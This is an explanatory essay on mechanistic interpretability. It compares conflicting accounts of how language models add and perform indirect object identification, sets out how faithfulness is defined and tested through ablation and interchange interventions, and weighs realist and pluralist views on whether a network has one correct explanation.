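# Can several incompatible explanations of one neural network all be faithful, and how can faithfulness be tested?

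## What is being explained, and what "faithful" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a very long chain of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down the method the trained network uses to do its task, so researchers have to work it out by looking at the network's internals and experimenting on them. They hope to produce an explanation, which is a description of the steps from input to output that is short enough for a person to follow.

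Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a researcher studying a neural network knows every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, can change any internal value, and can repeat each experiment perfectly. Biologists cannot do all of this with a cell. Yet researchers who study the same network often give different accounts of how it works.

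Two studies give different explanations of how language models add. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three mid-sized models adding whole numbers below 100 and concluded that all three use a single procedure, the "Clock" algorithm. In their account, the model represents each number as a set of positions on dials that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps, plus one component that grows with the number. It adds by turning one number's dials by the amounts on the other's and reading off the sum. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and found a "bag of heuristics", meaning many unrelated rules that each detect a pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of the answers that fit it.

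Explanations can also disagree about which parts of the network perform a task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran standard analysis software thousands of times on one model, GPT-2 small, varying only settings that published work treats as acceptable. The task was indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name of the person who receives the drink. Of the two most common results, one credited the model's early layers and the other its late layers. Peer review does not prevent such disagreements, since *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) opens with two reviewed studies that contradict each other about the same mechanism.

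### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a computing unit in a network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. With weights 2 and −1, the inputs 3 and 4 give an output of 2, and the inputs 1 and 4 give 0. The numbers that a network's units produce while processing a particular input are called activations. They change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same.

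Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer computes from the results of earlier ones. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, a layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads move information between positions in the text, and the MLP, a block of neurons, transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running sum of activations that later layers use as input.

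A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron that is active on the word "blue", is near zero otherwise, and pushes the output towards blue things when a researcher increases its activation. That neuron represents blue, but many neurons are active on several unrelated things, so researchers more often look for a feature as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations.

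Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why single neurons respond to a mix of features. Under this hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons. Two neurons can hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. When one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each of the other two directions is −0.5, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes it. This works well when few features are active together. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since mixed neurons can also arise when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

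If features overlap like this, someone has to pull them apart. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to do so. It rewrites a vector of activations $h$ as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary, $h \approx Dz$, where $D$ holds the entries and $z$ their strengths. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

that is, the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the strengths, so that only a few entries are active at a time. Each entry is a latent, and researchers propose it as a feature. They look at the texts on which it is most active and give it a label, say "Texas". Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, note that nothing in the training objective rewards readability. The labels come afterwards, from whoever does the inspecting.

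A transcoder similarly approximates a step of the computation. It is trained to predict a layer's output from the layer's input using a few active latents, and can then replace the layer. One latent might detect "Dallas" in the input and add "Texas" to the output. A researcher who studies the transcoder learns how the replacement works, but not necessarily how the original layer does.

A circuit is a part of the network said to be responsible for a given behaviour, usually a set of components and the connections between them. For example, Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit in the model Llama3-8B. It consists of the first MLP, a few attention heads that copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and late MLPs, which raise the score of the right answer at that position.

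### Testing an explanation by intervention

Researchers form hypotheses by observing activations and test them mostly by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove a component, or replace its activation with something uninformative such as its average, to see what changes. Kantamneni and Tegmark ablated only the dial directions in GPT-J's activations and found that performance on addition fell about as much as when they ablated the whole activation vector. Nikankin and colleagues instead ablated everything outside their circuit. On a scale where 0 is the score with every component ablated and 1 is the score of the intact model, the circuit alone scored 0.96.

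Researchers can learn more by replacing an activation with a meaningful alternative. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put a "California" feature in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas step had played no part in the original answer, the swap should not have changed the answer in this way.

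An interchange intervention makes this systematic. The researcher copies an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose a network sums three numbers, and the proposed explanation is that it adds the first two and then the third. The partial sum for 4, 5, 6 would be 9. If the researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold that 9 into a run on 1, 2, 3, the output should change from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as the share of such swaps after which the explanation and the network give the same output. An alignment map specifies which activations count as the partial sum. Causal abstraction is the relation in which the simple algorithm and the network respond alike to matching interventions.

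### Plausible, predictive, faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its result. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing the two. They did not invent the terms (they trace "faithful" in this sense back to 1985), but later work often starts from their distinction. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model arrived at it.

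Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures only plausibility. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether people make better decisions with an explanation does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because they could tell from the highlights which answers to trust, but every highlight would still misrepresent what mattered to the model.

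An explanation is predictive if it gives the network's outputs correctly, whatever steps it uses to reach them. Predictiveness is much easier to measure than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rested on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that were true, a perfectly predictive explanation would also be faithful.

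Different algorithms can do the same job. Quicksort and mergesort, which *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* also uses as an example, both sort lists. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 2, mergesort cuts it into halves, sorts each half to get 1, 3 and 2, 4, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks an item, such as 3, puts everything smaller on one side (1, 2) and everything larger on the other (4), and sorts each side in the same way. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4.

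So "this machine runs quicksort" correctly predicts a mergesort machine's output on every list, but it is false. We can only discover that by looking at the machine's intermediate steps. Midway through this list, a mergesort machine holds the sorted pair 1, 3, which quicksort never forms. An interchange intervention also distinguishes the two algorithms. If we replace 1, 3 with the pair 1, 5 from a run on 5, 1, 4, 2, the mergesort machine returns 1, 2, 4, 5, which the quicksort explanation gives no reason to expect.

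Researchers use "faithfulness" both for matching a network's outputs and for matching its internal steps. Nikankin and colleagues, following common usage, call their circuit's score of 0.96 "faithfulness", though it compares final outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement of outputs behavioural faithfulness and agreement of the steps explanatory faithfulness. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) adopt their definition of explanatory faithfulness. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations at layer $i$, and $s_i$ the activations the explanation implies for that layer. The explanation is faithful over a set of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at each layer.

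Faithfulness in this sense comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for a graded standard because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out and would fail a yes-or-no test. Faithfulness also depends on the set of inputs. An account of how a network adds numbers below 100 could be faithful for those numbers and wrong for longer ones. Gauderis and colleagues tighten the definition by requiring enough detail to rebuild what each component covered by the explanation does, within a chosen error. They refer to components rather than layers because one step of a computation can spread over several layers. They also distinguish agreement on ordinary inputs from agreement under interventions, and only the second makes an explanation causally faithful.

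Šekrst and Geld discuss a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into English text and another copy turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activation. They argue that a sentence can carry enough information to identify the activation while being wrong about what the activation does.

### Incompatible explanations and identifiability

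Two explanations can differ without conflicting. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call two explanations incompatible when they explain the same behaviour of the same network and simplify it in the same way, but posit different algorithms or different locations for the same algorithm. For example, a network could compute exclusive or, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas agree on all four input combinations, but only the first has a step that detects A and B together, so an explanation that attributes one formula to the network conflicts with an explanation that attributes the other.

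The part of the definition about location is easier to dispute, because a network could contain two working copies of the same step. Two explanations that each identify a different copy are incompatible only if each is presented as describing the whole mechanism.

Explanations that differ only in level of detail can all be true together. For example, "it sorts the list", "it runs mergesort" and a printout of the machine's instructions can all describe one computer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of assembly code, which is a less detailed but fully precise description of what the hardware does with bits of memory. Changing the level of detail always yields further explanations. At one extreme, a circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes.

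In real cases it can be hard to tell whether two explanations contradict each other or describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. The two accounts of addition seem to conflict, because the model uses an algorithm in only one of them, but the heuristics could be a more detailed description of the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark also describe individual neurons in terms of the dials, and a neuron that reads a dial with period 10 would look like a rule about last digits to someone inspecting it alone. Nikankin and colleagues would probably disagree, since they regard earlier findings of periodic number representations as only part of a more complex mechanism. Settling the question would take an explicit translation from one account into the other, or an intervention for which they predict different results.

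When explanations really are incompatible and pass the same tests, the tests have what statisticians call an identifiability problem. Suppose a quantity $y$ depends on $x$ through two parameters, $y = (a + b)x$, and $y$ is always five times $x$ in the data. The data then establish only that $a + b = 5$, so 2 and 3 fit perfectly, and so do −10 and 15. Determining $a$ and $b$ individually requires an extra assumption, such as $b = 4a$, or a new experiment that changes $a$ while leaving $b$ alone. More data of the same kind will not help. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, which they call identifiable if only one meets the chosen standards of validity. In small networks that they could search exhaustively, many explanations met the usual standards.

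Researchers draw different conclusions from this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that there is one right account of how a trained network works, and that explanations match it to varying degrees. Pluralists think several different explanations of one thing can all be legitimate. Other researchers see the surplus of explanations as a sign that the present standards are too weak, and look for stricter ones. Pragmatists ask only that an explanation help predict or control the network, and do not mind if another does so equally well.

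## The case for one right account

On a given input, every neuron in a trained network takes a definite value, and changing that value has a definite effect on the output, regardless of who studies the network. An explanation that says what step a network performs and where is a claim about those values and effects, so it is either true or false. If one researcher says that GPT-2 small performs the IOI task in its early layers, another says that it does so in its late layers, and both claim to have described the whole mechanism, at least one of them is wrong.

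Realists about mechanism, who hold that only one account is right, accept that two incompatible accounts may both pass every test anyone has run. They think this shows a gap in the evidence and gives no reason to believe the network has two mechanisms. In the same way, the evidence from a burglary committed by one person can fit two suspects.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's behaviour on a given set of inputs has only one "ur-explanation", the idealised explanation that other explanations are supposed to match. It explains the behaviour in terms of the structures the network learned. They expect networks to learn structure because trained networks do well on inputs outside their training data, which is possible only if they have picked up regularities in that data. They equate structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and a starting position can reproduce a long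 table of a pendulum's positions over an hour.

The ur-explanation need not be elegant. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow that a network may have memorised some answers or may rely on a bag of faulty heuristics. So realism by itself doesn't favour the Clock over the heuristics as an account of addition. It only implies that the two can't both be right where they really conflict.

### What a mechanistic explanation has to be

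Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the tools a chatbot can call. An ontic explanation refers to real parts of the network, not convenient fictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation follows the chain of causes from input to output without a gap. Saying that temperature predicts ice cream sales, or that the heart is there to pump blood, does not trace such a chain. A falsifiable explanation is one that some possible experiment could show to be wrong.

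The ontic requirement matters most when explanations conflict, because two descriptions of the real parts of one network must be consistent with each other. Conflicting idealisations can both be kept, since each can be useful for a different purpose.

But a definition can't establish that the parts we name are real. Someone who doubts that a network has one correct division into parts will also doubt that any explanation meets the ontic requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also offer a more testable standard, which consists of three conditions from Jacqueline Harding's work on when activations represent a property. A proposed feature can fail any of them. For the "Texas" feature in the Dallas example, the activations must carry information about whether Texas is relevant. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at tasks that depend on it. The activations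 must also be able to misrepresent, so if a researcher copies them into a run on a sentence about Ohio, the model should start to treat the sentence as being about Texas.

They also concede that the best explanation depends partly on what the reader already understands and wants to do, and that methods come with assumptions. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour wants more precision than someone who only wants to steer it. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that few are active at a time. I don't think any of this refutes realism, because readers can choose the true explanation that suits their purposes without making a false one true.

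The harder problem for the realist is that agreement about the weights doesn't establish one right account. Researchers who study GPT-2 small all have the same weights, but they disagree about how to group billions of multiplications into a few steps and variables, and nothing in the weights labels one grouping as correct. The realist needs a reason to think that some groupings reflect the network's own structure and others are the researcher's invention.

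### Why a nonlinearity singles out the neurons

Part of that reason is mathematical. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $a = 3$ and $b = -1$, and a unit in the next layer computes $2a + b = 5$. We could also describe the layer by the sum $s = a + b = 2$ and the difference $d = a - b = 4$. In those terms, the same unit computes $1.5s + 0.5d$, which is also 5. The two descriptions give the same output for every $a$ and $b$, and the computation gives no reason to prefer either one.

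The same is true for any number of units. If a layer's activations are $h$ and the next layer computes $Wh$, we can pick any invertible matrix $M$, describe the layer by $Mh$, and replace the next layer's weights with $WM^{-1}$. The result is unchanged because $WM^{-1}Mh = Wh$. There are infinitely many choices of $M$, so in a purely linear network there is no unique answer to which quantities a layer "really" holds.

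Each neuron in a neural network applies a nonlinear function to its own value. ReLU, for example, sets negative numbers to zero, so $(3, -1)$ becomes $(3, 0)$ and the next unit computes 6 instead of 5. But applying ReLU to the sum and difference, $(2, 4)$, changes nothing because both are positive, so the next unit still computes 5. The result therefore depends on whether the network applies ReLU to $a$ and $b$ or to $s$ and $d$. The only changes of description that preserve ReLU's action are reordering the neurons and multiplying them by positive constants.

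Researchers therefore call the neurons' individual values privileged axes. We can describe the layer in terms of $s$ and $d$, but we have to convert back to $a$ and $b$ to say what the network does next. This holds even for a network with random weights, so it shows that the neurons are natural parts of the arithmetic, but not whether training gives each neuron a distinct job.

### When shared information forces shared neurons

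In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove a result that connects privileged axes to training. Their question comes from neuroscience, where researchers compare artificial networks with brains and disagree about how strict the comparison should be. Yamins and Nayebi consider two networks, A and B, and look at the values in each layer just before the nonlinearity.

Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if a fixed affine map (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) turns A's values into B's on every input in the task. The map must be one-to-one, so that B's layer keeps all the information in A's. The networks are strongly aligned if each neuron in A can be paired with a neuron in B whose value is the same up to a constant factor. Networks with values $(a, b)$ and $(a + b, a - b)$ are weakly but not strongly aligned.

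Yamins and Nayebi prove that for a hard enough task, weak alignment at two adjacent layers implies strong alignment at the earlier one, even though strong alignment looks much more demanding.

The proof depends on which neurons the network uses. A ReLU neuron is "used" if its value is negative on some of the task's inputs and positive on others, and the next layer gives it nonzero weight. A neuron whose value is always positive passes through ReLU unchanged and behaves as if the layer were linear, so it can again be described in more than one way.

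A used neuron puts a kink in the next layer's values. If $b$ is fixed at 1 and $a$ increases from $-2$ to $2$, the output of neuron $a$ in network A stays at zero until $a$ reaches 0 and then rises, so the next layer's values have a kink at $a = 0$. An affine map could remove the kink only by multiplying by zero, which weak alignment doesn't allow because it discards information. Doubling the values and adding 7, for instance, changes slopes of 0 and 1 into slopes of 0 and 2, but the kink stays at $a = 0$.

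Network B applies ReLU to $a + b$ and $a - b$. With $b = 1$, it has kinks at $a = -1$ and $a = 1$ but not at $a = 0$, so no affine map can turn A's next layer into B's. If the two networks are instead weakly aligned at the next layer, B must have a neuron that crosses zero exactly where $a$ does. Two affine functions that are zero at exactly the same points are multiples of each other, so this neuron is a rescaled copy of $a$.

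This argument applies to every used neuron, so the remaining question is how many there are. Let $d$ be the number of neurons in A's layer. Let $m(\varepsilon)$ be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of that design can perform the task with a loss (a measure of error) of at most $\varepsilon$. If A achieves that loss, it must have at least $m(\varepsilon)$ used neurons, and each has a partner in B, so

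$$\text{fraction of A's neurons with a match in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m(\varepsilon)}{d}.$$

If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 80 of them, at least 80 per cent of the neurons match. For an easy task that needs only 5, the guarantee falls to 5 per cent. Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version for softplus, a smoothed ReLU, in which the function's curvature replaces the kink.

Real networks never align exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi add an approximate version in which the guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows. They also show that alignment at the last layer spreads back to earlier layers under stronger assumptions: the networks are minimal, meaning roughly that they have no redundant units, and training does not push the weights into a rare set of exceptional cases. They leave to future work whether real networks meet these assumptions.

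A measurement by Thobani and colleagues, which Yamins and Nayebi reproduce, gives some reason for caution. Image networks trained from different random starting points match closely, up to a linear map, before each nonlinearity, but much less well after it. Yamins and Nayebi read the drop as a sign that the neurons are used. But if all the neurons matched one to one, with the same signs, the networks would also match after the nonlinearity, so at most part of each layer can be shared in this strict sense.

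### From two networks to two explanations

Yamins and Nayebi compare two networks that solve the same hard task, so the theorem doesn't show that only one explanation of a single network can be right.

To apply it, we would have to write each explanation as a runnable network whose units apply the same kind of nonlinearity, and then show that each is weakly aligned with the original network at two adjacent layers. If both explanations passed, each would have to contain a copy of every used neuron in the earlier of those layers in the original, so they would agree about those neurons.

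Most explanations would not meet that standard. One that only predicts outputs correctly has not been shown to match the original at any internal layer. The result about alignment spreading backwards lets us infer an internal match from matching outputs only if the networks are minimal, and a transcoder with many more latents than the layer has neurons is unlikely to be minimal. The transcoder also matches the original only approximately, and how much error the theorem allows depends on constants that nobody has worked out for such a case.

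Even a successful application would settle only questions about the individual parts. Two researchers could agree about every neuron and still disagree about which neurons carry out a step together, or what algorithm the steps make up.

The argument also applies to only some parts of a transformer language model. Yamins and Nayebi find privileged axes inside the MLPs and the attention heads but not in the residual stream, which has no nonlinearity acting on each coordinate. The theorem therefore does not help show that a particular set of residual-stream directions is the right one for explaining a model.

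### Can anyone read the neurons?

Neurons are the natural parts of an MLP in a mathematical sense. The realist's case would be much stronger if they were also individually understandable, but for several years most researchers thought they were not.

The superposition hypothesis was the main reason. According to Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), researchers had concluded from it that a network could combine unrelated features in many almost equally good ways. They would therefore learn almost nothing from the mixture in any one neuron, and would have to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder before studying them. The best-known example of such a mixture was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Early measurements on language models were also discouraging. In a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the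 median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In an automated study at OpenAI the same year, about 1.7 per cent of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

Superposition is compatible with realism, since a network could have one true set of features that is hard to find. But researchers then have to estimate those features by training dictionaries, and separately trained dictionaries can contain different features. If individual neurons are readable, researchers can all start from the same neurons.

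Neurons in many current models can take negative as well as positive values, so Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts the two signs, or "poles", separately. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata now estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function and about 7 per cent have two related functions. Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent. Many poles that seemed to respond to a mixture of unrelated things turned out to respond to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

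Cammarata also revisited InceptionV1, an image classifier in which researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is strong evidence that a shortage of neurons did not cause the difficulty in the original model. It is weaker evidence about what the original neurons were doing, since the improved classifier is a different network.

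The essay is informal, and Cammarata warns that the 90 per cent depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) rely less on judgement in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many MLPs, called experts. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later ones use its output, rather than looking only at which texts activate it, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

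They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model that saw only the description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- Simulating the neuron's strong activations from the description recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired after ablating it.
- Agents could use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

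I put more weight on the simulation than on the 95 per cent figure. Random text is an easy contrast, because a description that captures only the general topic is usually enough to reject it. In the simulation, a description has to supply values that the rest of the network can use. Even there, over a quarter of the repairable damage remained, and the result is for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated jobs.

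Shone and Dunlap (2026) approach the same question through neurons' outputs in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written for Anthropic's fellows programme. When a neuron is active, it adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs may therefore contribute the same thing each time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a neuron in layer 28 adds the name "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's output is easy to understand, but it looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, and an automated description of the inputs that activate it does not mention John.

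They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so more than 1 per cent of neurons could still have several meanings, each contributed in a different context. But under superposition one would expect neurons to contribute unrelated concepts together quite often, and they seldom do.

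Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used the neurons' output vectors to steer models about as effectively as trained methods did. The labels helped them choose neurons that changed behaviour in the intended way, which makes it harder to dismiss the labels as stories that happen to fit the examples.

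Readable neurons don't rule out superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in MLP neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Yamins and Nayebi draw a similar boundary for privileged axes.

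### How many neurons an explanation needs

An explanation also has to be short enough to follow, and the evidence for this is less favourable. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of expert-neuron activations on each token and ablated the rest, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. But their figure leaves out an additional expert that is active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) includes it and finds that the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the model's active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduces this to 12 per cent for the same rise in loss.

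The same post reports tests of 23 open models. To preserve nearly all of their predictive ability, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody can follow an explanation with 286,000 parts, however clear each part is, but an explanation of one behaviour may need far fewer.

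Individual facts are spread out as well. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so they are still interpretable, and the model recalls the fact through several paths. Two researchers who disagree about where a fact is stored may therefore each have found a path that contributes to the answer.

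### Other texts and other units

Within days of Goodfire's paper, a pseudonymous critic, testingthewaters, raised a different worry. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) argues that the results depend on the prompts and documents used to produce them, and asks for tests on gibberish, on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. These requests are reasonable because researchers often want explanations so they can predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem has a similar limit, because whether a neuron counts as used depends on whether the task's inputs push it across zero. A neuron that looks idle or has one clear function on ordinary text might do something else on a jailbreak.

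If a description fails on new text, the realist can say that it was incomplete and that a better one would cover both the old text and the new. But we shouldn't treat today's neuron labels as the fundamental explanation of the network on every possible input.

A more basic objection is that showing that neurons are good units does not show that other units are wrong. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and built a method for tracing circuits directly among neurons. Their result removes a major reason for preferring sparse autoencoders, but equal sparsity is not a reason to prefer neurons either.

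To choose between the neuron circuit and the latent circuit, the realist has to return to the nonlinearity. The network computes with neurons, whereas researchers train the sparse autoencoder afterwards, so a circuit of neurons describes the network's actual arithmetic and a circuit of latents translates it into other terms. That is a good reason to start with neurons and check any other account against them, but it doesn't make an accurate translation false.

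## The case for several right accounts

If a circuit of neurons and a circuit of latents can both describe a network accurately, a realist needs a further reason to say that only one is right, and pluralists doubt that such a reason exists. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that researchers often describe their goal as finding a network's "true" features or carving it at its joints. This way of talking assumes that a network divides naturally into one set of parts, regardless of what anyone wants to explain about it.

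Williams and colleagues object that researchers rarely examine the assumption, although it affects how they interpret their results. They do not try to prove it false. For example, when researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations, one latent often splits into several narrower ones. Anyone who expects a single true set of features will see this as a problem, but a pluralist may accept both sets as descriptions at different levels of detail, like a road atlas and a street map.

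Williams and colleagues draw their main argument from biology. A researcher who studies memory can treat the firing of a brain cell as a simple event, while another can explain the firing by the channels that let ions through the cell's membrane. Both describe mechanisms, one nested inside the other, and the lower one is no more real than the higher one. Which matters more depends on the researcher's goal. Similarly, the best decomposition of a neural network for controlling its outputs may not be the best one for detecting deception. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how closely they match a unique "real" structure.

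In practice, this standard excludes many of the accounts that a realist would reject. For example, if an account places a partial sum in layer 5, but changing layer 5 has no effect on the answer, the account is a poor guide to intervention. Pluralists and realists differ mainly over what to do when two decompositions both do well by this standard. A pluralist may keep both, while a realist will want to know how they fit together and, if they conflict, which one is wrong.

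### Levels, interests and partial models

Williams and colleagues take the idea of nested mechanisms from Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience. Craver also proposed a test of whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Changing the part should change what the whole does, and vice versa. Ion channels pass this test as parts of a firing brain cell. Craver's levels of mechanism are therefore more than ways of describing a system, because an experiment can show that a proposed part does not belong.

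In *Vision* (1982), David Marr distinguished levels of explanation by the questions they answer, using a cash register as an example. We can ask what it computes and why (sums, because that is how prices combine), what procedure it follows (say, adding digits from the right and carrying), and what physically carries it out (gears or electronics). Many procedures can add, and many devices can run the same procedure, so answering one question does not answer the others. But any particular cash register follows a particular procedure.

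Craver and Marr explain why there can be accounts at several levels. Mitchell (2023), in *The landscape of integrative pluralism*, explains why no single account is likely to replace them all. Every useful scientific model leaves something out, and a model that left nothing out would be like a duplicate of the thing itself, and about as hard to understand. Mitchell's example is protein folding. Physicists model the energies of the protein's possible shapes and treat the surrounding water as uniform. Chemists describe how parts of the protein attract or repel water, but leave out the other molecules in the cell. Biologists include those molecules, some of which help the protein fold. These models can inform each other, but it may not be possible to translate one into another.

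A neural network's weights are a good example of Mitchell's duplicate, since they reproduce the network perfectly but explain almost nothing about it. Unlike biologists, though, researchers who disagree about a network can check their accounts against this complete description.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021) compares scientific models to maps. A cartographer chooses what to include according to the map's purpose, but the map can still be accurate or inaccurate. Angela Potochnik, whom it discusses, argues that many differences between scientific approaches last because researchers' interests lead them to study different causal patterns in the same phenomenon. To correct a particular error in a model that adds numbers, one researcher might study the rules that its individual neurons follow, while another might study the dials to learn how the model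 represents numbers in general.

None of this shows that neural networks in particular need several accounts. In *Scientific pluralism*, Kellert, Longino and Waters (2006) think that some phenomena need more than one account, and that only research can show which ones.

### An interpretation depends on a choice of variables

Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva state the point about levels mathematically in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat a network's computation as a causal model, a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the input and earlier variables. An interpretation is a causal abstraction of this model, usually with far fewer variables, and an alignment map links the two. The interpretation's output must match the network's within a stated error.

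A network might sum three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, by adding the first two and then the third. One interpretation has a variable for the partial sum, $p = x + y$, and computes the output as $p + z$. Another has a variable only for the output, $x + y + z$. Both are valid, because the second makes fewer claims about the same computation. If the network works digit by digit, a third interpretation could include every digit and carry. The definition gives no reason to prefer any of these sets of variables, so an interpretation is valid only relative to the set someone has chosen.

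This also explains why a circuit is always an interpretation of itself. If we map each variable to itself, the interpretation has the right values and responds correctly to every intervention. We can also describe any network with a single variable, the output, and the rule "whatever the network computes". That description is accurate about outputs but contains no steps. Useful interpretations fall somewhere between these two in detail.

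Sun and Toneva prove that comparing two networks becomes trivial if, to avoid choosing a level, we say they run the same algorithm whenever they share an interpretation at any level. Any two networks with the same outputs share the one-variable interpretation, so a quicksort machine and a mergesort machine would count as running the same algorithm.

Their proof also includes a network that seems to have two contradictory explanations. The network runs two circuits with the same outputs side by side and averages their results. Suppose both circuits add three numbers, but one starts with the first two and the other starts with the last two. Given 1, 2 and 3, both return 6, and so does the network. Sun and Toneva show that each circuit counts as a valid abstraction of the whole network if we consider only interventions on inputs and outputs.

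Intervening on an internal value gives a different result. If we replace the first circuit's partial sum, 3, with 9, that circuit returns 12, the other still returns 6, and the network outputs their average, 9. Someone who thought the first circuit was the whole mechanism would have predicted 12. So each account is right about part of the network, but an account of the whole has to include both circuits and the averaging.

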